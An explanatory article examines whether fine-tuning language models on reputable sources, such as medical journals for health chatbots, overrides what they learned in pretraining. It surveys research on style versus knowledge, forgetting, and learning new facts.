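# Does fine-tuning on trusted sources override what a language model learned in pretraining?

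## What it can mean that a model was trained on reputable sources

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large, mixed collection of text, much of it from the web, and then usually on smaller collections chosen for a purpose. Companies that offer health or news chatbots often advertise that the model was trained on reputable sources, referring to the smaller collections. Many readers conclude that its answers come only from those sources. Whether they are right depends on how the later training changes what the model learned earlier.

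Recent examples come mostly from medicine. In November 2026 Apple launched a study app that it says answers health questions only from trusted medical research. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) described Apple's partner OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, as "trained on sources like medical journals". Two months earlier the Canadian retailer Loblaw launched a chatbot called PC Chat. In CP24's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026), Muhammad Mamdani, who directs a centre for AI in medicine at the University of Toronto, said it differs from general chatbots in being trained on more than 1,000 Canadian clinical sources.

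Training on reputable sources is attractive because general chatbots can answer health questions poorly. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five of them health questions prone to misinformation, and expert raters found 49.6% of the responses problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). Newer models have since replaced those tested. In *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, OpenEvidence founder Daniel Nadler said that because the company trains only on peer-reviewed literature, its system is "never going to be at risk" of showing anything else.

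### How a model learns

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, the larger of which use a list of 250,624 tokens. A model is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token on the list.

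In training, a model predicts the next token at each position in a passage, and the training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss and moves on to more text. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true or who wrote it. A forum post about a cold that cleared up after antibiotics is scored the same way as a guideline that advises against antibiotics for colds, and a model trained on both learns to continue either.

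Developers call the first and largest run of this procedure pretraining. According to the K2 Team, it "gives the model most of its knowledge and its general language ability". Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The base model for a later stage is the model whose weights that stage starts from.

Fine-tuning takes several forms. In continued pretraining, developers keep training the model to predict the next token, using plain documents such as journal articles. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example prompts paired with the desired answers. In training on human ratings, people score or rank answers that the model has produced, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, often using a second model that predicts the scores. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater who checks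 a guideline before choosing between two answers passes on only the choice, so the training data need not include any of the guideline's text.

In any of these stages, a developer can train every weight or save computing power with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product, so the model calculates with W + BA. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds about 26.2 million numbers. At a "rank" of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 163,840 numbers, or about 0.6% as many. Because W doesn't change, deleting BA restores the base model.

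Fine-tuning with LoRA can still change a model's answers. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined models in which researchers had changed individual facts by editing the weights directly. Later fine-tuning on other material reduced the success of those edits by an average of 38.1% when it changed all the weights and 28.7% with LoRA.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, a search component picks passages that seem relevant from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt, the text the model responds to. The model can link to these passages in its answer, but it also has stored knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from its weights with no document in the prompt. A knowledge conflict occurs when a passage and the stored knowledge give incompatible answers. In that case, a link under the answer does not show whether the model used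 the passage or its stored knowledge.

### The scale of the two stages

Four of the six K2-Horizon models were pretrained on 22 trillion tokens. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a small fine-tuning set to implant a false claim in a model. The set contained 40,000 machine-written documents that all assume the claim is true, plus 40,000 ordinary web documents. Assuming the machine-written documents average about 500 tokens each, they total 20 million tokens, or one for every 1.1 million tokens used to pretrain those four K2-Horizon models.

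Other fine-tuning runs are far larger. SmolLM3, an open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 37.5 billion in its final stages, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 1.269 trillion tokens of continued pretraining for an Indian-language model. A company can therefore accurately say it "trained further on trusted sources" whether it used 20 million tokens or sixty thousand times as many.

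The ratio alone does not determine which text prevails. Fine-tuning comes last, and 20 million tokens on a single claim may well exceed all the pretraining text about it. Slocum and colleagues, using a set of this size, often achieved considerable belief depth, their term for how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining.

### Six readings of the claim

In the strictest sense, "trained on reputable sources" means that developers started from random weights and trained the model only on such sources. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a review, describes a version of SciDeBERTa trained this way on a large collection of scientific papers. This standard is very hard for a chatbot to meet because pretraining requires so much text. Even the smallest K2-Horizon model, designed for phones, was pretrained on 5.03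 trillion tokens. PC Chat's 1,000 sources would have to average about five billion tokens each to match that.

More often, developers take an existing model and train it further. The same review gives the example of BioBERT, which started with the weights of the general-purpose model BERT and continued training on biomedical abstracts and articles. *BioPars* (2025) mentions a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on 4.2 million biomedical articles, and another conversational model fine-tuned on just 1,034 articles. The added text doesn't all have to be specialist. For the biological model *BioMatrix* (2026), developers mixed articles from the medical database PubMed with general educational web text to prevent "catastrophic forgetting" of the model's general language abilities. Most developers of a usable product would also want part of the earlier learning to survive.

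The sources may also reach the model indirectly. Annotators can consult a textbook while writing the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, or raters can consult one before scoring the model's answers. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the phrases "physician-informed design" and "built with physicians", which could describe this process but could equally describe doctors advising on the product's features.

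Another common meaning, in medicine and elsewhere, is that the model retrieves text from reputable sources when it answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, promises chatbot responses "drawn exclusively" from 12,000 vetted sources. The reputable sources may also be one part of a mixed training corpus. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* lists web crawls and public datasets alongside proprietary data from partners. If a medical journal were one of those partners, it would be true to say the model was "trained on medical journals", even though it also trained on a great deal of the web.

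The readings compare as follows, on the assumption that any base model had a general pretraining.

| Reading | How the sources reach the model | General web text behind the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on them alone | As training text | No |
| Trained further on them | As training text, after pretraining | Yes |
| Tuned on answers written from them | In the annotators' wording | Yes |
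| Rated by people who consult them | Through scores | Yes |
| Connected to them by retrieval | As passages in the prompt | Yes |
| Included in a mixed corpus | As training text among other text | Yes |

One product can be described in several of these ways. The headline of Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025) refers to learning, but in the article Jack Lindeman, an OpenEvidence executive, describes a search process with "a layer of conversational fluency on top". The Netter Library at Quinnipiac University classes OpenEvidence as a retrieval tool. Nadler speaks of about half a dozen models that hand tasks, including retrieval and ranking, to one another. These descriptions can all be accurate, since a company may train its search component on journals and have a different model write the sentences.

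How the models were first trained matters for Nadler's conclusion. He stresses that they have no connection to the public internet, which keeps web pages out of the prompt. But the weights would still reflect web pages if any component, including the one that supplies the fluency, began as a base model pretrained on the web.

It is also hard to tell how PC Chat uses reputable sources. PC Health, the Loblaw business that runs it, uses the words "informed by" and "grounded in" but doesn't name a base model or a training stage. The chatbot links to the sources behind an answer, which suggests retrieval but doesn't rule out further training.

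### The inference in five premises

To get from "trained on reputable sources" to "answers from reputable sources", a reader needs all of the following.

1. The sources were in the training data at a stated stage.
2. Training on them changed what the model states as fact, and not only its tone.
3. Where the sources contradict what the model learned in pretraining, the sources win.
4. What the model learned elsewhere no longer shapes its answers.
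5. An outsider can check all this.

The claim that a model was trained on reputable sources can be literally false for a retrieval product, because the model need not have been trained on the sources the product retrieves. The product may still answer from those sources if the model keeps to the passages in its prompt, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

A model that has learned a journal's style will sound more reliable whether or not its facts have changed, so tone should be considered separately from knowledge. A clinical manner is easy to mistake for clinical knowledge, and models seem prone to the same mistake. "They evaluate whether it sounds like something a trustworthy source would say," the researcher Omar says of language models in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*.

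A model could also follow its curated corpus wherever that corpus contradicts the web text from pretraining, and still rely on the web text for everything else. For example, cardiology guidelines don't cover sunburn, so a model fine-tuned on them answers questions about sunburn from its pretraining, in the same voice and under the same label. The fourth premise is therefore stronger than the third, and we think that, of all the premises, the advertising depends on this one most and addresses it least often.

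*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) observes that developers tend to make "general and unverifiable claims" about training data, especially for the stages after pretraining. It asks whether a clinician should trust a model without knowing if its training included credible clinical content. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide from the European Open Source AI Index, notes that developers often publish the fine-tuning data but keep the base model's data proprietary. An outsider can then read all the fine-tuning data and still not know what the model learned in pretraining.

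### Override, suppression and erasure

Antibiotics do not cure the common cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, but many people believe they do. A base model might absorb this myth from the web and repeat it. A developer might then correct it by fine-tuning the model on a curated corpus, a set of documents selected because their sources are judged reliable. If the model now answers no when asked "Do antibiotics cure a cold?", that answer has three possible explanations.

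Override means the new answer replaces the old one across phrasings, tasks and challenges. For example, the model gives the correct answer when a parent asks what to request for a child's runny nose, leaves antibiotics off a shopping list for the cold season, and holds its position when a user insists that antibiotics worked last winter. Suppression means the old answer has stopped appearing in outputs, but the information behind it remains in the weights. The old answer might return in response to unusual wording or after unrelated further training. Erasure means the information is no longer in the weights.

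In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can suppress what a model learned in pretraining without erasing it. They pretrained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the models could forget, and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models' use of the omitted rules soon fell from one half to nearly zero. Their internal representations of those rules hardly changed until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps, and in the meantime the models could still interpret the omitted rules when these appeared in their input. The experiment tested grammar rules rather than medical beliefs, but the team found an analogous pattern in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

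Erasure is also much harder to demonstrate. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says that "true forgetting" requires a model to behave like one trained from scratch without the data. Testing this for the cold myth would require pretraining a second model on a corpus without any text that asserts the myth. Without that comparison, a tester can only try to bring the old answer back, and may fail because they asked the wrong questions. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites work in which researchers recovered supposedly deleted facts by rephrasing questions or examining a model's internal states.

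A health chatbot does not need to have medical myths erased, and erasing them would probably make it worse. A pharmacist has to know that people believe antibiotics cure colds in order to correct them. The fourth premise requires that the myth no longer influence the advice, and a thorough override could achieve that with the myth still in the weights. But no short list of questions can distinguish override from suppression.

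### When the reputable source is wrong

Even a model that satisfied every premise would be only as reliable as its sources. In 2024 Thunstrom and colleagues published a paper on an invented disease, bixonimania, and left obvious clues in it that it was a hoax. Within a month Microsoft's Copilot was calling the disease an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026). A filter that admitted documents because they look like scholarly papers would have admitted this one. Official standing doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The US government promises that its chatbot, America.gov, answers "only from official government sources", but *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports that some of its answers were wrong when a physician asked it 37 health questions.

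Reputable sources also go out of date. Nadler cites OpenEvidence's own estimate that medical knowledge doubles every five years. A company can add a new guideline to a retrieval collection the day it is published, and Lindeman told Healthcare Brew that OpenEvidence adds material as soon as it appears. But a model's weights change only with more training, so a model fine-tuned on last year's guideline keeps that version until somebody trains it again. If its pretraining included the previous version, it may retain both.

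## Whether fine-tuning teaches style or knowledge

Fine-tuning on medical journals might teach a model their facts or only their tone. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) makes the best-known argument that fine-tuning mostly changes style. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, mainly teaches it what form its replies should take. A base model can continue a question in many ways, for example with more questions, as in an exam paper, or with a forum quarrel. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning teaches it to pick the continuation a helpful assistant would write.

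### LIMA's thousand examples

To test the idea, the team fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared one style.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading products of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. More data of the same kind didn't seem to help. When the team trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed flat. But adding 30 sample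 dialogues to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

The argument from these results to the hypothesis has four steps:

1. A thousand examples are enough to make a model answer well.
2. The examples contain few of the facts in its answers, so those facts came from pretraining.
3. What the examples supplied was therefore mostly style.
4. Fine-tuning in general supplies little else.

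Step 2 is sound. LIMA could write a shakshuka recipe and a comedy routine about a Californian power company, and 1,000 examples can't contain the material for every such request. Step 3 follows for this training set. Step 1 depends on what "well" means, because the raters reported which response they preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

Step 4 doesn't follow, because Zhou and colleagues didn't try to teach facts. They chose their examples for varied prompts and a uniform style, so their experiment can't show that facts are unteachable. They presented "few examples suffice" as a consequence of the hypothesis, and confirming a consequence gives a hypothesis only some support. A thousand examples could be enough to teach the format even if other examples could teach a great deal of medicine.

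### Scaling up, and news the model had not seen

In the main reply, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or multi-step questions, and scored them on standard tests. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). For example, if b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. They also used GPT-4o to classify the errors in mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, much as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

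They also showed that preference can be a poor guide to accuracy. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. On multi-step questions, it preferred the more accurate model. Human raters might have judged the mathematics better, though in the LIMA study GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

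The part of the reply most relevant to a curated corpus is a test on 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended. For each event, the team wrote a direct question, such as which artist had 2023's most streamed song on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy they had first fine-tuned, using no new facts, to reason in steps.

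| How the model got the news | Base model: direct | Base model: two-step | Reasoning-tuned: direct | Reasoning-tuned: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Continued pretraining on the events | 35% | 16% | 34% | 39% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the direct questions | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| Event placed in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The direct scores after supervised fine-tuning are easy to overrate, because the models had trained on the same questions. They had not trained on the two-step questions, on which the reasoning-tuned model rose from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning had therefore given it facts it could use, about events that its pretraining text is unlikely to have described. Continued pretraining on the bare events helped much less, so the wording of the training data evidently matters. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*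 (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) has since shown that a model can learn new facts and a way of answering separately.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts much of the superficial alignment hypothesis. It argues that most gains after pretraining come from drawing out abilities the base model already has, and that this is usually more efficient than teaching new ones. But it rejects the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can improve a model's reasoning far more than a change of tone would.

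### Isolating the superficial part

Researchers have tried to separate fine-tuning's effects on style from any deeper changes. In its last calculation, a language model multiplies h, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze everything that computes h in the base version of Llama 2. They trained only an addition to W, called ΔW, so that the scores (W + ΔW)h imitated those of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's fine-tuned version. The resulting model computes the same h as the base model for any given text, but it can favour different next tokens. Chen and colleagues describe any of Llama 2-Chat's behaviour that ΔW can reproduce as superficial.

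| Test | Model size | Base | Base with patch | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered in the most harmful way | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics solved | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Answers both truthful and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The patch reproduced all of the safety improvement. By the team's calculation, it recovered on average 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The mathematics share was lower in two other models, at about 25% for Mistral 7B and 38% for a small Qwen model.

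One problem shows that the patched model can set out its steps like the chat version and still get the arithmetic wrong. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. The patched model correctly found the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat version gave the correct total of $694.

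The truthfulness result is relevant to medical myths because the questions come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. At the smaller size, the patch recovered nearly all of the improvement without changing the layers that process the question. The base model may already have had the information for most of the truthful answers but tended to give the popular ones instead. The patch may also have taught it cautious phrases that score well. In either case, a model can stop repeating that antibiotics cure colds without having learned any new medical facts.

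### Counting the bits

By this point "superficial" had meant few examples, a quickly reached ceiling and a change to one matrix. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces these with the length of a computer program. Take a task T, such as school mathematics, and a target score δ, such as 90% correct. The complexity of the task at that score is the length of the shortest program P that reaches it:

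C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program written from scratch would have to encode English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), excludes the length of a pretrained model's weights, θ, and counts only what someone must add to them, such as a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a pair of LoRA matrices, along with a little code. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model holds about the task. The hypothesis is that C(T_δ | θ) is small for many tasks with a large C(T_δ).

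Without any additions, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding a program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as ninety words of plain text, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improved on that. But the pretrained version of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. After developers had fine-tuned SmolLM3 and a smaller Olmo3 in the usual way, programs larger than about 10,000 bits made little difference, partly because the fine-tuning data included problems of the same kind.

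These results resolve much of the dispute. A pretrained model can need very little information to do most of a task well, as supporters say, but far more to gain the last few points, as critics say. LIMA's thousand examples and the rising scores of Raghavendra and colleagues are compatible because the amount of information needed depends on the target score.

No procedure can compute the shortest program, so every measured length is an upper bound. A short program proves that an adaptation can be small, but when the measured program is long, a shorter one may still exist. The team declined to set a length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, but they rejected Chen and colleagues' dividing line because retraining only the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

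The tasks in the study were mathematics, translation and instruction following, which differ from learning new facts. Suppose a clinical guideline answers a question for which the pretrained model assigns equal probability to 1,000 answers. Any program needs about 10 bits to supply the right one (log₂ 1,000), so 4,358 bits could cover fewer than 440 such questions. If the model has already learned both a myth and its correction, choosing between them takes far fewer bits, because one short instruction to follow medical consensus might settle thousands of cases. A small curated corpus could therefore do a lot to bring out medical knowledge from pretraining but add very little that is new.

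### Three claims that people run together

The claim that "fine-tuning only teaches style" can mean three different things: that fine-tuning can teach mostly style, that it usually does, or that it can never teach anything more.

There is strong evidence that fine-tuning can teach style while adding little knowledge. LIMA's fine-tuning examples supplied almost none of the facts in its answers, and Chen and colleagues reproduced the entire safety improvement by changing only the last matrix. A company could therefore fine-tune a model on a curated corpus, describe the training accurately, and sell a product whose facts still come from the web.

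There is good evidence that one common practice, supervised fine-tuning on general collections of instructions and answers, usually teaches style rather than knowledge. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way with LoRA differed from their base models mainly in how they began each sentence. Using 52 or even 326 times as many examples did not noticeably improve their factual accuracy. In a medical test, models trained with LoRA on 1,000 general examples were rated more factual than models with every weight trained on 52,000 medical examples. However, ChatGPT had written those medical answers, so a corpus of real guidelines might do better. Ghosh and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fine-tuning in general.

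Measurements inside models also suggest that fine-tuning largely preserves how they store facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, traced where models hold simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They copied internal states from a true statement into the processing of a false one and noted which copies made the model answer "true". The resulting maps for Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning had correlations of about 0.98 to 0.998. Internal states from the base model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned one, but the reverse often failed, so fine-tuning had also added something. The fine-tuning data presumably agreed with the pretraining data on these facts, and a corpus that contradicts the web might change the model more.

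Training on human ratings has a built-in tendency to keep what the base model had, because developers usually penalise the model for moving away from it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out the consequence. If the base model gives answers a and b with probabilities p₀(a) and p₀(b), the ideal result of training gives them probabilities q(a) and q(b) such that

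log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

where R is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model says that antibiotics cure colds nine times as often as it says they don't. The correct answer becomes the more common one only if its reward is higher by more than 2.2β. An answer that the base model practically never gives stays out of reach unless the penalty is weak or the developer supplies the answer some other way. So when doctors only rate a chatbot's responses, they mostly select from what it already says. For a model tuned on ratings or general example answers, the sensible default is that its facts come from pretraining unless its developer shows otherwise.

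Fine-tuning can teach a model knowledge as well as style. The two-step news questions are enough to show this, and Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. They had a model rewrite a chosen set of Wikipedia articles as paraphrases, questions, analogies and other study material, about 4 billion words in all. Training on this text raised the share of obscure questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from 7% to 66%, while training repeatedly on the original articles raised it only to 16%. The articles had probably been in the pretraining data, so some of the gain may have come from strengthening what the model had already weakly learned. That explanation doesn't work for the news events.

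Teaching a model a broad field is harder than teaching it a small set of articles. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many articles, recall of the original set fell substantially. They restored it by making larger changes to the weights at each step and mixing in more general pretraining text. In *AFCS* (2026), 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining on synthetic text raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on a hard factual test only from 3.6% to 5.6%. Skills the model lacks may be even harder to add. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning every weight fails to teach them unless it lasts about as long as pretraining did.

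So a curated corpus can change what a model knows. A developer who claims this happened can test it with questions that the corpus answers and the base model gets wrong, worded differently from the training text. A higher score after fine-tuning would show that the answers had changed, but not by itself that the facts were new to the model. Asking the base model each question many times would help check this, because if it sometimes gives the right answer, fine-tuning may only have made that answer more common.

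## Adding facts the model did not know

Fine-tuning can teach a model facts it did not learn in pretraining, such as the approval of a drug last month or a guideline for a disease so rare that the web hardly mentions it. But the model sometimes learns these facts in a form it can't use, and it often loses facts it already had. These problems arise even though new facts should be the easiest case for the claim that a model answers from its reputable sources, since they don't have to displace something false the model had learned.

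### Measuring what a model already knows

Researchers test whether a fact is new to a model by questioning the model before fine-tuning it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard method in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short factual questions, using 10 prompts per question, each with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers for each question to sort the facts into four categories.

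| Category | Top answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Correct at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

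About 36% of the facts were labeled Unknown. The label seems mostly right, because models fine-tuned on other questions correctly answered at most 3.2% of the questions about Unknown facts. However, a fact still counts as Unknown on this test if the model would answer correctly once in a thousand attempts.

The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its performance peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A simple formula fitted the results well:

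accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is Unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%.

Some of the lost accuracy was on facts the model had known well. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at its peak to 55.8% at the end of training. Researchers often call these new errors hallucinations. Stopping training early or changing the training answers for Unknown facts to "I don't know" avoids most of them, but neither helps a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

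Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later controlled studies in which fine-tuning on Unknown facts also increased errors in long answers.

### How new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured the damage more directly. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion weights) on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, such as which country a place is in. They left other HighlyKnown facts out of the training to see how it affected them.

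In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the untouched facts reached 93%. Then it began to learn the Unknown facts, and accuracy on the untouched ones fell by about 15 points. There was no such drop when the team left the Unknown facts out of training, so the new facts caused it rather than fine-tuning itself. Accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points in two other models, which had 7 and 8 billion weights. It fell further on MaybeKnown facts, by 18 to 21 points across the three models.

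Kaplan and colleagues next trained only some of the weights. A language model's layers contain attention weights, which control how information moves between positions in the text, and feed-forward weights, which transform the information at each position. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward weights to stored facts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Untouched known facts |
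|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights protected the old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and preventing it required training only one type of attention matrix.

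They had more success with self-distillation, which lets the model learn new facts but penalises other changes in its predictions. They first trained the model on the known facts for one pass and saved a copy, the "teacher". They then trained on the full set with the loss

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the ordinary next-token loss. L_distill is the average, over the token positions in the training examples, of

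τ² · KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v on the model's list, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for v and q(v) is that of the model in training. The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows when the model in training assigns low probability to tokens that the teacher assigns high probability. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ divides the scores before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 gives likely tokens more influence. The team used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

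With this loss, the model learned 93.4% of the new facts and kept 90.8% accuracy on the untouched ones. LoRA kept 83.4% accuracy on the untouched facts at its best setting, and a penalty on changes to the weights kept 80.9%. In a similar experiment with invented places, a penalty covering only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as the full penalty, while one covering 76 random tokens gave no protection. Apparently, the ranking of plausible answers is what needs protecting.

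The effect was smaller on more ordinary training data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, accuracy on untouched facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard training and 1.7 points below its peak with self-distillation. Standard training left accuracy only 2.6 points below the base model's, and the test had just 229 questions.

### Why similar names interfere

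Training a model on new facts could damage its recall of old ones in several ways. The training might teach the model to answer even when it hasn't learned the answer, or the model might run out of capacity to store facts. The new facts might also interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions and countries were the same for both, so a habit of answering blindly or a shortage of room in the model should have done similar damage. But training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on untouched facts by 39 points, while a million about places with random identifiers lowered it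 by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, partly scrambled names caused intermediate losses, which were larger when the base model's internal representations of the names were more similar to those of real cities.

A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. Let each subject x have a key k_x, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and each answer y a direction u_y. The memory W is the sum of u·kᵀ over all stored facts, and the score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀWk_x. One training step on a new fact with answer a changes the score of y for an old subject by about

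η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the size of the step, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions, and ⟨ , ⟩ measures how far two lists of numbers point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. If enough such pushes add up, Greece overtakes Italy. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many the model will lose.

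New drug names are often designed to share syllables with older ones, such as the ending "-mab" for monoclonal antibodies. Kaplan and colleagues did not test drug names, but fine-tuning on text about new drugs might well impair a model's recall of facts about existing ones.

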